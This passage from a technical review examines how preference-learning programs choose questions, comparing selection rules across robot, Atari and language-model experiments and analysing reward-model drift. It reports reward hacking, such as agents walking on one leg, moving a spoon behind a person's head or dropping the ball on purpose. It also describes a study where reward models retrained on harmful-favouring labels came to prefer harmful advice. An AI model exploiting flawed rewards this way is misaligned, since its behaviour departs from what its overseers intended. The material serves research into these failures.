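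Removing any one of DUO's three criteria (uncertainty, relevance and variety) made its results worse. This suggests that variety adds something to the other two, but removing the clustering step may change the timing of the questions as well as their variety. Clustering removes questions from each batch, so DUO takes longer to use up its budget. Its later questions therefore concern a more capable agent and are chosen with the help of a better reward model.

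Feng and colleagues tested the effect of timing on the Quadruped walking task by changing the other methods' settings to spread their 1,000 questions over a longer period too. All of them improved, but DUO still did best, so asking questions later accounts for only part of its original lead on this task. The researchers report this control for only one task, so it is unclear how much timing matters on the other six.

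In one test, a real person already familiar with the task tried to teach the Quadruped to stand and wave its right hind leg, answering 150 questions from DUO and 150 from PEBBLE. In 10 trials after training, DUO's robot performed the movement every time, while PEBBLE's could hardly stand up. But the result comes from one person, and the 10 trials all test the same trained agent. Reinforcement learning results often vary a lot between training runs, so the test is weak evidence of how often DUO would succeed with other people or on another attempt.

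### When to ask

Researchers can also choose when to ask questions. Christiano and colleagues, for example, asked more of them early in training. Answers collected later can correct finer details, because the agent's behaviour is by then closer to what people want.

Lee and colleagues compared three schedules with the same total number of questions, using PEBBLE and a perfect synthetic teacher. The uniform schedule asked the same number in every session. The other two changed the number during training, roughly in proportion to these factors:

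$$\text{decreasing: } \frac{T}{t+T} \qquad\qquad \text{increasing: } \frac{T+t}{T}$$

Here t is the current time step, and T sets how quickly the number changes. When t equals T, the decreasing schedule has fallen to half its starting rate and the increasing one has doubled. Compared with the first session under the uniform schedule, the first session was twice as large under the decreasing schedule and half as large under the increasing one.

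Neither schedule brought a large gain in most environments, and Lee and colleagues conclude that both are less effective than asking at a uniform rate. Each result is an average over 10 runs. The early questions may have mattered less than in 2017 because PEBBLE first lets the agent explore without any reward, so even the first clips show fairly varied behaviour.

This is compatible with the Quadruped control, in which asking over a longer period helped every method, because the two experiments changed different things. Lee and colleagues varied how many questions went into the early and late sessions, while Feng and colleagues kept asking questions for longer. A program can ask most of its questions early and still save some for the end of training, when the agent may do things that nobody has judged before.

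Fixed schedules also don't adjust to what the agent is doing. Lee and colleagues suggest that an adaptive schedule might work better. DUO's clustering step is a simple form of adaptive scheduling, because it selects fewer questions when the candidates are alike and saves the rest for later sessions.

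## Whether chosen questions beat random ones

Any selection rule should be compared with drawing pairs at random, which needs no ensemble, no scoring of candidates and almost no computing time. A fair test changes only how the program picks the pairs, keeps the training method and number of labels the same, and repeats the training often enough to rule out luck. Few experiments come close. For example, QPA beat methods that pick pairs by disagreement, but it also changes how the policy trains, and it draws its pairs at random from the agent's latest behaviour. DUO's lead came partly from asking its questions later.

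### Measuring label efficiency

Researchers can fix the number of labels and compare the resulting agents, or fix a level of performance and count the labels needed to reach it. Christiano and colleagues took the second approach when they compared people with the synthetic teacher on Atari. On many games, agents trained on 5,500 human labels performed about as well as agents trained on 3,300 synthetic labels, which is 40% fewer.

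Because learning curves flatten, a selection rule can look much better when measured by labels saved than by return gained. Suppose random selection reaches a return of 800 with 500 labels and 820 with 1,000. A rule that reaches 820 with 500 labels raises the return by only 2.5% but halves the number of labels needed to reach 820.

Performance can mean the agent's true return or the reward model's accuracy on comparisons it has not trained on, and one can improve without the other. PreferenceEKF, for example, produced more accurate reward models than competing methods but no better policies. True return is closer to what people care about, but it depends on how well the benchmark's own reward captures that. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) trained a simulated two-legged robot on the benchmark's hand-written reward, and the robot earned the maximum score by walking on one leg.

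Chance variation between training runs makes it hard to compare methods. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, returns on the Quadruped walking task had a standard deviation of about 300 points between runs. With three runs per method, the difference between two averages has a standard error of 245 points, and with ten runs it is 134. Researchers would need 72 runs of each method to reduce it to 50, so that a true difference of 100 points would stand out. Many of the experiments below used three to five runs per method.

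Label counts also leave out computing time. IDRL spends many hours training candidate policies, which is worthwhile if an expert supplies the labels but not if labels are cheap.

### What B-Pref's simulated teachers can and can't show

Nearly all the evidence comes from synthetic teachers, so it matters how they answer. The teachers in B-Pref, the 2021 benchmark, are all one program with different settings. It answers a query in this order:

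1. If even the better clip earns less than a set threshold, skip the query.
2. If the two clips' total rewards differ by less than another threshold, declare a tie.
3. Otherwise, draw an answer at random from the probabilities below.
4. Flip that answer with probability ε.

For clips of H time steps, the probability of preferring clip A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta (S_A - S_B)}}, \qquad S = \sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}\,r_t$$

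where r is the true reward. The perfect teacher has an unlimited β, a γ of 1, an ε of 0 and thresholds of 0. Each of the other five teachers changes one setting. The noisy teacher has a β of 1, the mistaken one an ε of 0.1, and the short-sighted one a γ of 0.9. With that γ, the last 22 steps of a 50-step clip carry about 90% of the weight.

These settings affect selection rules differently. A perfect teacher is equally reliable however close the two clips' true rewards are. The mistaken teacher errs on 10% of answers, whether the pair is close or not. If a reward model gives even odds on a pair, the mistaken teacher's answer still carries 0.53 bits of information, compared with one bit from a perfect teacher. The noisy teacher's answer carries almost no information if the true rewards are close, as with the two similar speeds in the plate example. Of the six teachers, only the noisy one becomes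 less reliable as pairs get closer, which also seems to be true of people.

Also, no B-Pref teacher combines two weaknesses, overlooks the same detail every time, or changes its standards partway through. A selection rule that does well with all six teachers could still do badly with a person who does any of these things.

Lee and colleagues score an agent by dividing its average return by that of an agent trained on the true reward. They repeat each experiment ten times and report the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the results before averaging, so one unusual run has less effect. Few later comparisons have been as careful.

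### Robots and games from 2017 to 2021

Christiano and colleagues ran the first test in their 2017 paper, as part of an ablation study that removed one component of their method at a time. One version kept the ensemble of reward models but picked queries at random, which isolated the effect of choosing them. Another used a single reward model, also with random queries. They gave each version 700 synthetic labels on the robot tasks and 5,500 on Atari, and averaged the results over five runs and three runs respectively. On some tasks, choosing queries by the ensemble's disagreement made the agent perform worse than picking them at random.

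This comparison was a stricter test of the selection rule than many later ones. The candidate pairs all came from the agent's latest behaviour, so pairs chosen at random were also relevant.

A year later, a group that included several of the same researchers selected clips at random instead. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents on nine games with up to 6,800 labels. They would have preferred to select clips by uncertainty, but the ensemble's uncertainty estimates gave no improvement over uniform random sampling and slowed updates to the reward model.

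The 2021 PEBBLE experiments compared random selection with selection by two measures of uncertainty, disagreement among three reward models and the entropy of a single model's prediction. Over ten runs with 1,400 labels, both measures beat random selection on the Quadruped walking task but gave no extra gain on the simpler Walker and Cheetah robots. The pattern was similar for robot arms. Lee and colleagues found little difference on the easy tasks of closing a drawer and opening a window, but selection by uncertainty generally gave better results on four harder tasks.

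B-Pref repeated the test on Quadruped with budgets of 1,000 and 2,000 labels and more selection rules. Disagreement and entropy again did best. The coverage rule, which selects pairs with dissimilar states, did no better than random selection and took longer to compute.

So the same rule helped on Quadruped, made no difference on Walker and hurt performance on some of the 2017 tasks. Task difficulty may partly explain this. On an easy task, a few hundred random labels may already be enough to train a good reward model, so choosing better questions wouldn't help. This agrees with Clarke's view that the benefit depends on the task. But Atari games are hard too, and ensembles didn't help Ibarz and colleagues there.

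The candidate pools also differed. PEBBLE's candidates include behaviour the agent has long abandoned, so a selection rule can improve more on a random draw than it could if all the candidates were recent. No one has tested how much of the Quadruped result this explains.

### Recorded behaviour and benchmarks that can't measure rewards

In online training, the choice of questions changes the agent, which then changes the clips available for later questions. With a fixed set of recorded behaviour, every selection rule picks from the same clips. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) compares selection rules in this setting. The program picks pairs of clips from the recordings, fits a reward model to the answers, and trains a policy on the same recordings with the learned rewards. The agent never acts in the environment during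 training.

They first tested whether standard benchmarks could reveal a bad reward model. In the recordings for 17 tasks, they replaced every reward with either zero or the dataset's average reward. Neither gives a policy any information about the goal, so if the policy still does well on a task, good performance on that task is not evidence of a good reward model.

Let G be the return from training on the true reward, A the return with average rewards, Z the return with zeros, and R the return of a random policy. The loss from having no reward information is

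$$\text{degradation} = \frac{G-\max(A,Z,R)}{G-\min(A,Z,R)}$$

or zero if that is negative. In a small maze, G was 104.4 and the best result without reward information was 56.5, so the degradation was 87%. For recordings of a moderately skilled HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, the returns were 4,096 and 3,984, a degradation of only 2.5%. On several tasks, the meaningless rewards worked better than the true ones.

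This happens because many offline algorithms come close to imitating the recordings. With every reward set to zero, the algorithm used here copies them exactly, so it performs well if they show an expert. Rewards matter when the recordings are random or come from many different tasks, because the algorithm then has to select the parts worth copying.

Shin and colleagues kept the five tasks with a degradation of at least 20%. The table shows scores for random selection and four rules, averaged over three runs with a synthetic teacher. Training on the true reward scores 100 and a random policy scores 0. "Dropout" means the uncertainty came from one network with parts switched off at random.

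| Task | Random | Ensemble, disagreement | Ensemble, mutual information | Dropout, disagreement | Dropout, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 | 88.0 | 61.3 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 | 52.6 | 44.4 |
| HalfCheetah, random recordings | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 | 84.4 | 91.7 |
| Merging traffic | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 84.2 |
| Kitchen robot | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 | 48.5 | 65.4 |

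Ensemble disagreement beat random selection on four of the five tasks. Shin and colleagues say in their discussion that it did so on all five, but their results show random selection well ahead on the traffic task. With dropout, the same two rules did worse than random selection in nine of ten cases. The quality of the uncertainty estimate therefore mattered more than the formula applied to it. A rule that relies on bad estimates can do worse than one that ignores uncertainty, because it keeps using labels on the wrong comparisons.

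The individual numbers could easily have come out differently. On the kitchen task's original scale, training on the true reward earns only about 0.3, so the difference between 79.6 and 158.8 is roughly a quarter of a point. The maze runs used only 10 to 15 comparisons, so one lucky question could have affected the result. Ensemble disagreement also had the higher average on 10 of the 11 other tasks tested, but on those tasks a policy does nearly as well with no reward information.

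In a pilot study, six people each labelled 100 randomly chosen pairs from the medium maze, and the selection rules then picked from these stored answers. Ensemble disagreement again did best, with a return of 122.6 against 134.6 for the true reward. This is encouraging because very few of the comparisons used human answers. However, Zhou and Biyik found no such benefit with crowd-sourced labels.

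### Larger savings from other changes

A more recent experiment found a small gain from choosing pairs. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains agents for several teachers who want different things, fitting a separate reward model to each teacher's answers. It normally draws pairs at random. On a running task with two objectives, the paper compares random selection with an entropy rule that scored ten times as many pairs as it needed and kept the most uncertain ones. Over five runs, the entropy rule stayed slightly ahead on both objectives.

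Adikari and colleagues conclude that the amount of behaviour in each query matters significantly more than which clips the program picks. With 300 queries per teacher, agents trained on clips of 35 steps or a single step learned faster at first, but those trained on 50-step clips overtook them and kept improving after the others had levelled off. The study tested clip length and clip choice on only one task, and it used synthetic teachers, which don't get tired when judging long clips.

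Other experiments have saved many more labels by changing what the agent does before anyone answers a question. Ibarz and colleagues first had the agent imitate human demonstrations, which typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. In Qbert, an agent with demonstrations did better with 1,100 labels than one without them did with 6,800. In PEBBLE, letting the agent explore before the first question improved its final performance on Quadruped. A selection rule can only pick from behaviour the agent has produced, and these changes improve that behaviour. They can be combined with a selection rule, but someone with limited time would do better to try them first.

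### Two opposite results with language models

Many developers of language models now use direct preference optimization (DPO) instead of a separate reward model. DPO trains the language model itself to make preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely. Two papers from spring 2026 tested whether choosing the pairs of responses to compare works better than picking them at random, and reached opposite conclusions.

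In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained four small models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters: Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The tasks were harmlessness, helpfulness and instruction following. At each step, the model being trained wrote several responses to each prompt, the program picked pairs, and an automated judge labelled them. The judges ranged from DeBERTa, a small and weak reward model, through the stronger Skywork and the safety-focused Beaver to OpenAI's GPT-5 family.

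The selection rule first kept the prompts on which the model's responses had the highest entropy, then picked the pairs of responses with the largest difference in implicit reward. In DPO, a response's implicit reward measures how much more likely the model has become to write it since the start of training.

Each setting had three runs. The main measure was the win rate, or how often the judge preferred the model's response after this training to its response before. The second measure was the change in average accuracy on seven standard tests of general ability. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, model and judge, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. This table shows some of the largest differences.

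| Task, model and judge | Random: win rate | Random: change in accuracy | Chosen: win rate | Chosen: change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B, GPT-5-mini | 85% | +0.5 | 66% | +0.7 |
| Helpfulness, Llama-3.2-3B, Skywork | 93% | −1.6 | 72% | −0.4 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-5 | 55% | +0.1 | 49% | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, Gemma-2B, Beaver | 55% | −9.6 | 76% | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, Gemma-2B, DeBERTa | 79% | −12.4 | 97% | −0.4 |
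| Instructions, Llama-3.2-3B, DeBERTa | 81% | +1.1 | 44% | −9.4 |

Choosing pairs also made each cycle of selection and model updating about 20 times as long, at 181 seconds compared with 9 for random selection. A program supplied the labels here, so getting more of them would have been faster than choosing pairs this way. If people had been comparing long responses, three minutes of computing would have cost less than paying them for a few answers.

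Oh and colleagues see one exception in favour of choosing, Gemma-2B on harmlessness, where random selection severely reduced general ability with two of the judges and chosen pairs did not. They suggest that selection may protect fragile models from collapse, but the evidence is weak. With the Beaver judge, the average loss of 9.6 points had a standard deviation of 15.9 over three runs, which fits one run that lost about 30 points and two that hardly changed. If one run collapsed with each judge, then two of the 12 runs with these judges collapsed, and both would be in the random group 23% of the time by chance. In the last row of the table, the collapse happened with chosen pairs.

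The win rate is also a weak measure, because the same judge labelled the training pairs and decided the wins. In one run with the Beaver judge, Gemma-2B ended up giving only empty responses, yet its win rate was still above 70%.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) found large benefits from choosing which responses to compare. Thirty language models from 12 families responded to each of about 60,000 prompts. For each prompt, the program picked two of the 30 responses, and a large language model judged which was better. An ensemble of small reward models learned from these judgments and guided the next choices. The researchers then used the finished set of pairs to train a new 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, a new reward model.

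Three of the five rules tested come from earlier work on learning from comparisons, and two are new. To see the main difference, suppose the ensemble estimates that response A has a reward between 1 and 3, while responses B and C each lie between −1 and 1. The probability that B beats C could then be anything from 0.12 to 0.88, while the probability that A beats B lies between 0.50 and 0.98. InfoMax, one of the earlier rules, asks about B and C because it picks the pair with the widest range of probabilities. DeltaUCB, a new rule, asks about A and B because it picks the pair with the highest possible probability. The other new rule, DRTS, draws plausible rewards at random from the ensemble's estimates and pairs the response that looks best with the one that looks worst.

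The table gives the improvement over the starting model. The fine-tuning score is the average of four tests of mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general quality. The reward model's score comes from RewardBench 2. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 in fine-tuning and 0.02 in reward modelling as noise.

| Selection rule | Responses to judge per prompt | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
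|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax: most uncertain pair | 2 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling: two likely best responses | 2 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| DRTS: likely best and likely worst | 2 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB: largest possible gap | 2 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Best and worst of all 30, according to the judge | 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| Best of four random responses and one of the others | 4 | +0.036 | +0.287 |
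| Always a large and a small Qwen model | 0 | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Fine-tuning on pairs chosen by either new rule improved models well over twice as much as fine-tuning on random pairs. Models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of the chosen pairs beat models trained on 60,000 random ones. The largest gains came on AlpacaEval 2, the test of general quality, but the rules keep a clear lead without it, with DRTS averaging +0.083 and random selection +0.036. The new rules also did well with three other sets of prompts. With two alternatives to DPO, random selection came much closer to the new rules if it had plenty of data.

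The savings were smaller for the reward model, which needed about 40,000 chosen pairs to match one trained on the full set without active selection. Choosing the most uncertain pairs was no better than choosing at random for the reward model, and clearly worse for fine-tuning. The results therefore support choosing which pairs to ask about, but not choosing the most uncertain ones.

The last row shows that the judge's answers mattered little for some purposes. That rule always pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model and labels the larger model's response as better. It produced the best fine-tuned model without using the judge. Its reward model was by far the worst, probably because it was trained on only two models' writing. Melikidze and colleagues note that their method saves labels but not computing, since 30 models have to answer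 every prompt.

### Why the two results differ

The most likely explanation is that the pools of candidates differed. In the experiments by Oh and colleagues, all the responses to a prompt came from one model at one moment, so most were probably about equally good. Melikidze and colleagues used 30 models of very different ability. If the quality of 30 responses follows a bell curve, two random ones differ by 1.1 standard deviations on average, while the best and worst differ by about 4.1. A rule that finds the extremes therefore gets a much clearer contrast than a random draw when the standard deviation is large, but it can't gain much in absolute terms when all the responses are alike.

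The papers' selection rules differ less than their conclusions. Oh and colleagues call their rule uncertainty-based, but its second stage selects for large predicted gaps, much as DeltaUCB does. The important difference may be where the predictions come from. Oh and colleagues used the implicit rewards of the model being trained. DPO fits these rewards with the same loss as an ordinary reward model, so a label that matches a confident prediction changes the model little. If one response's implicit reward is already 3 higher than the other's, the gradient has size 0.05 when the judge prefers that response and 0.95 when the judge prefers the other. Picking the largest gaps therefore collects many labels that match the model's predictions and barely change it, and a few that contradict them and change it a lot.

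*ActiveUltraFeedback* used a separate ensemble to predict the gaps, then trained a new model on the pairs. Every implicit reward is zero at the start of DPO training, so the gradient has size 0.5 for every pair, even if the ensemble could easily predict the answer. A large gap therefore doesn't shrink the gradient at that point, and it makes a wrong label less likely. This explanation fits both results, but nobody has tested it by running both rules on the same pool.

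The papers also measured different outcomes. A DPO pair is both a question and training text, since the model learns to write more like the preferred response. A selection rule can therefore improve the fine-tuned model by supplying better text to imitate, even if the answers add no information about anyone's preferences. The answers and the variety of the responses matter more when training a reward model, and random selection was much more competitive there. Training a reward model is also closer to choosing clips for a robot, as is Gleave and Irving's study of summaries, where chosen comparisons were no better than random ones. Programs produced all the labels in the two 2026 papers, so neither paper measured how many human answers a rule would save.

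### What the theorems prove

In the simplest cases, choosing the questions can be shown mathematically to greatly reduce how many are needed. In the plate example, suppose the owner never makes a mistake when comparing speeds between 0 and 10 metres per second. Each comparison of two speeds reveals which side of their midpoint the preferred speed lies on. A program that always halves the remaining range needs seven questions to find the preferred speed to within 0.1 metres per second, while one that picks the midpoints at random needs about 200.

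Two theorems extend this to noisy answers and many features. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, Ji, He and Gu (2024) consider a program that receives prompts one at a time, proposes two responses to each, and decides whether to ask which is better. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, answers follow a formula like Bradley-Terry, and the best response to every prompt has a reward at least Δ higher than any worse one.

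The program asks only if its uncertainty about the pair exceeds a threshold Γ. Each answer shrinks the uncertainty in the direction of that question, so only about d/Γ² questions can ever pass the threshold. To recognise the best response reliably, the program needs a Γ of about Δ/√d. Substituting this gives a limit on the number of questions that grows as

$$\frac{d^2}{\Delta^2}$$

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. The total regret, meaning the reward lost by not always giving the best response, grows as d²/Δ. Neither limit grows in proportion to the number of prompts, so the program eventually almost stops asking.

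The limit is useful only if there are few features and the best response stands out. With a Δ of 0.5, d²/Δ² is 400 for 10 features and 4 million for 1,000. A practical version for language models used about half the labels and matched ordinary DPO trained on all of them. This comparison doesn't show that a chosen half is better than a random half.

The 2025 work by Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, which applies the statistical theory of experimental design, covers agents that act over many time steps. Its square-root limit on regret also assumes known features and Bradley-Terry answers. Waiting for the determinant to double before each batch limits how often the program has to interrupt anyone. If the determinant starts at 1 and each question has a feature vector of length at most 1, then after T questions it is at most (1 + T/d)^d. It can therefore double at most

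$$d\,\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{T}{d}\right)$$

times. For 10 features and 10,000 rounds, that is about 100 batches.

Both theorems give an upper bound on how many questions one algorithm needs, but neither proves that choosing questions at random would require more. They also take the features as given, whereas a neural reward model has to learn its features from the same labels. Until it has learned them, its uncertainty estimates can lead to the wrong questions being chosen, as apparently happened with dropout in the experiments by Shin and colleagues.

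## What it means for a reward model to drift

However well a program chooses its questions, the answers cover only a small part of what the agent will do. Reward-model drift is a growing gap, during training, between what the reward model rewards and what people intended. One way to make this precise is to draw pairs of clips from the agent's current policy, π_t, and count how often the current reward model, r̂_t, ranks them the wrong way round:

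$$g(t) = \Pr_{(A,B)\sim\pi_t}\big[\hat r_t \text{ and the person rank } A \text{ and } B \text{ in opposite orders}\big]$$

Drift means g(t) rises as training goes on. Because g(t) depends on the policy, the reward model and the person, a change in any of them can raise it. A reward model can drift even if its weights never change, because the agent may move on to behaviour that the model ranks inaccurately. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a similar definition for language models, comparing how well a reward model predicts preferences on its training data with how well it does so on the optimised policy's responses.

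The measure g(t) can rise somewhat even if the reward model is as good as before, because a skilled agent's clips are often about equally good, which makes them harder to rank.

A constant gap between the reward and true accuracy is not drift. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small language model on questions with known answers, so the researchers could check the reward for all 25,600 responses in a run. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the model's true accuracy for all 100 training steps, and the model never found a way to inflate the reward.

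Other papers use similar terms for different things. *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) uses "reward drift" for the distance between a trained reward model and an ideal shared one. Limited and biased data cause this drift, which can exist before the agent starts training. Reward exploitation describes what the agent does, and it also happens with hand-written rewards, as when PEBBLE's walking robot earned the maximum score on one leg.

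### Causes that look alike

An agent that behaves badly may have a bad reward model, but there are other explanations. In their Atari experiments, Ibarz and colleagues tried to separate four:

1. The reward model fails to fit the labels.
2. The agent fails to maximise the learned reward.
3. Some labels are mistakes.
4. The person labelling wants something different from the game score.

Only the first two are possible with a synthetic teacher that makes no mistakes, so comparing human with synthetic labels shows the combined effect of the other two. The researchers added errors to the synthetic labels to estimate the effect of mistakes alone.

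This list leaves out two problems, which the table below includes. The first is a reward model that fits every label but misjudges behaviour that nobody labelled. The researchers saw this when they froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent on it. The second is retraining that makes the model misrank clips it used to rank correctly.

| What has gone wrong | Closest cause in the 2018 list | Example |
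|---|---|---|
| The policy has moved to behaviour that the labels never covered | None | Endless volleys in Pong |
| Retraining has changed the ranking of old behaviour | None | Reward models that start to favour harmful advice |
| The reward model never captured the intention | Failure to fit the labels, but only in some cases | A feeding robot that moves the spoon behind the person's head |
| The labels are wrong or express another goal | Mistakes, or a different goal | A passive player in Montezuma's Revenge |
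| The reward is sound but the agent fails to learn | Failure to maximise the learned reward | A running robot that falls far short of an expert |

### The Pong volleys

In a 2017 experiment, Christiano and colleagues trained an agent to play Pong with all the labels collected at the start of training instead of throughout. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless volleys. The labels were synthetic, so human error can't explain this.

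The likely reason is that a beginner at Pong often misses the ball and rarely wins a point, so labels on its clips show that missing is bad but contain little information about winning. The reward model may have ranked those early clips correctly. Once the agent could return every ball, the reward model had to rank winning shots against other returns, and the early labels included few such comparisons.

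*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies the same problem in language models. The reward model learns from the original policy's responses but then has to score responses from a policy that keeps moving away from the original. The paper shows that the resulting estimate is inconsistent for the new policy, so even unlimited labels on the old responses would not correct it.

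The paper's remedy is to retrain the reward model with importance weights. For example, if the current policy is four times as likely as the original one to produce a response, that response counts four times as much. This improved results in summarisation and chatbot tests. However, weighting can only use existing comparisons, so it could not have taught the Pong reward model about winning shots if none of the clips showed one.

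Language-model developers also commonly penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point. The penalty is based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are. *Controllable AI* (2026) points out that the penalty limits how far the policy can move but does not fix the reward.

### How retraining changes old rankings

Refitting the reward model changes its scores for past behaviour. An agent that learns from stored experience may then still be using rewards from an earlier version of the model. PEBBLE avoids this by recalculating the stored rewards, and Lee and colleagues found that doing so significantly improved results on the Quadruped walking task. The new rewards can still be wrong if the latest model ranks behaviour incorrectly.

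Those rankings can be poor for behaviour that the agent no longer shows. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) varied how much a simulated running robot practised while they collected a fixed number of comparisons. With more practice, the robot ran better, but the reward model was worse for training a new robot from scratch. Most of the labelled clips showed good running with eight million steps of practice, while those collected with one million covered good and bad running more evenly. The researchers suspect that the reward model overfitted to good running and so guided an untrained robot poorly.

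This evidence is indirect, because McKinney and colleagues did not check whether earlier versions of the reward model had ranked clumsy running correctly. They also found no significant effect of this kind in simpler environments with few states.

Keeping the old labels should protect the old rankings. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* over four rounds of labelling and training, with a large reward model providing the labels instead of people. Retraining on the labels from every round worked better than using only the newest ones. The gap between the small reward models and the large one narrowed with each round but did not close.

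By the fourth round, though, keeping every label also meant having four times as many. When Wolf and colleagues mixed old and new labels but kept the total constant, the results were only slightly better than with the newest labels alone, so most of the benefit probably came from having more labels.

*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) reports a much larger change in an experiment from October 2026. Puri and Prakash retrained two published reward models, based on Llama and Qwen language models with 8 billion parameters. One version learned from 1,000 pairs of answers to requests for medical advice, and another from 1,000 pairs about money. In both sets, each pair had a sound answer and a harmful but plausible one, and the label always favoured the harmful answer. A third version learned from 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the label favoured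 the politer one.

The test used 799 new pairs on eight subjects, including careers, law, sports and computer security. A different language model wrote them so that the reward models could not succeed by recognising one model's style. The results below are for the Llama model.

| Measure | Before | Politeness labels | Harmful medical labels | Harmful financial labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice scored higher, eight subjects | 0% | 9.5% | 87.6% | 97.6% |
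| Average score of harmful minus sound advice | −37.1 | −3.0 | +2.6 | +3.6 |
| Harmful answer scored higher, open-ended questions | 0.5% | 0.1% | 16.9% | 36.9% |

Leaving out the subject used for training hardly changes the first row, which becomes 86.0% for the medical version and 97.3% for the financial one. The Qwen model behaved similarly. Yet on the RewardBench 2 test, the retrained Llama models lost only 4.8 to 5.3 points overall and still scored higher than the original Qwen model.

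The effect was strongest on questions that resembled the training data. On the open-ended questions, the medical version favoured the harmful answer in 69% of pairs about a user's husband but in none of those about historical figures. Puri and Prakash conclude that the models seem to have learned something narrower than a general preference for harm.

The reward depends on the angle between a fixed direction and the network's internal representation of the answer. Retraining on any of the three sets of labels moved the representations of sound and harmful answers closer together, reducing the angle between them from about 28 degrees to about 4. A further turn of a few degrees was then enough to reverse the ranking, but only the harmful labels caused such a turn. After 10 of the 63 training steps, the score differences had shrunk a lot, but the models still usually favoured the sound answer.

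The harmful labels were deliberately wrong, so this experiment combines the effects of bad labels and retraining. The politeness version comes closer to isolating the effect of retraining. None of its labels favoured harm, but the large gap between sound and harmful advice almost disappeared, and some rankings reversed. The politer answers were also longer and more hedged, which may explain some of those reversals.

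Most versions come from a single training run, and nobody trained a language model on the altered rewards. The experiment shows how far a small, narrow set of labels can change a reward model, but not how much harm the change would do to an agent.

### Learning the wrong feature

A reward model can also be wrong from the start, even with plenty of accurate labels. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) call this reward misidentification in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. The learned reward does well on test comparisons but leads to poor behaviour when an agent maximises it. One cause is causal confusion, in which the model relies on a feature that merely accompanies good behaviour in the training data.

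They trained reward models for three simulated robot arms on 52,326 comparisons each, with labels from the true reward. The recordings came from an expert policy that took random actions between 0% and 100% of the time, to produce a range of good and bad behaviour. The test comparisons used separate recordings made in the same way. Each agent's result in the table is an average over three runs.

| Task | Test accuracy | Success after training on learned reward | Success after training on true reward | Predicted return of these two agents |
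|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | 45.0 and 3.4 |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | 277.2 and 124.0 |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | 16.6 and 10.3 |

The last column shows that, in each task, the learned reward gave a higher score to the agent that did the task worse. The fault was therefore in the reward, which the agents had succeeded in maximising.

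In the feeding task, the robot should bring the spoon as close as possible to the person's mouth. Most recordings showed the spoon approaching from the front. Let x be the spoon's position in centimetres, with negative numbers in front of the mouth and positive ones behind it. A simple version of the correct reward is −|x|, but the model learned something closer to x. Both rewards rank the positions −30, −10 and 0 in the same order, so the mistake can't be detected by comparing those positions. At +20, the correct reward is −20 but the learned one is +20, so the robot learned to move the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

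The reaching robot folded its arm and spun very fast. In the training data, higher speeds had gone with slightly higher rewards, and the agent exploited this weak correlation by moving far faster than anything in the recordings. When the researchers removed speed and other irrelevant measurements from the reward model's input, performance improved drastically.

These mistakes exist before the agent's first step, but g(t) stays low while the agent behaves as in the recordings. It rises when the agent moves into places where the wrong feature and the right one no longer match. Comparisons of clips from those places could correct the model, as they could in Pong.

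More clips don't help if the reward model lacks the information it needs. In another version of the feeding task, Tien and colleagues hid the data about the food from the reward model. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and succeeded only 4% of the time. An agent with the same limited view succeeded 99% of the time when it trained on the true reward, so the task was still learnable. On the scratching task, more labels and a larger network didn't solve the problem, but performance improved greatly once the reward model received a direct signal that the robot had scratched the itch.

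To keep the agent close to the recorded behaviour, the researchers trained a second network to recognise unfamiliar behaviour and penalised the agent for it. This made performance even worse, because the agent could exploit the second network too.

### Mistaken labels and other goals

Human labels worked clearly worse than synthetic ones in three of the nine Atari games that Ibarz and colleagues tested: Pong, Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge. In Pong and Breakout, the labeller cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The learned reward sometimes made it worthwhile to drop the ball on purpose, because the restart offered an easy hit.

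An agent may hit the ball without trying to score because its labels came only from the start of training, as in the 2017 experiment. Newer labels could then teach it to win points. But if the agent plays this way because the person labelling prefers hits to points, more labels from that person would make the problem worse.

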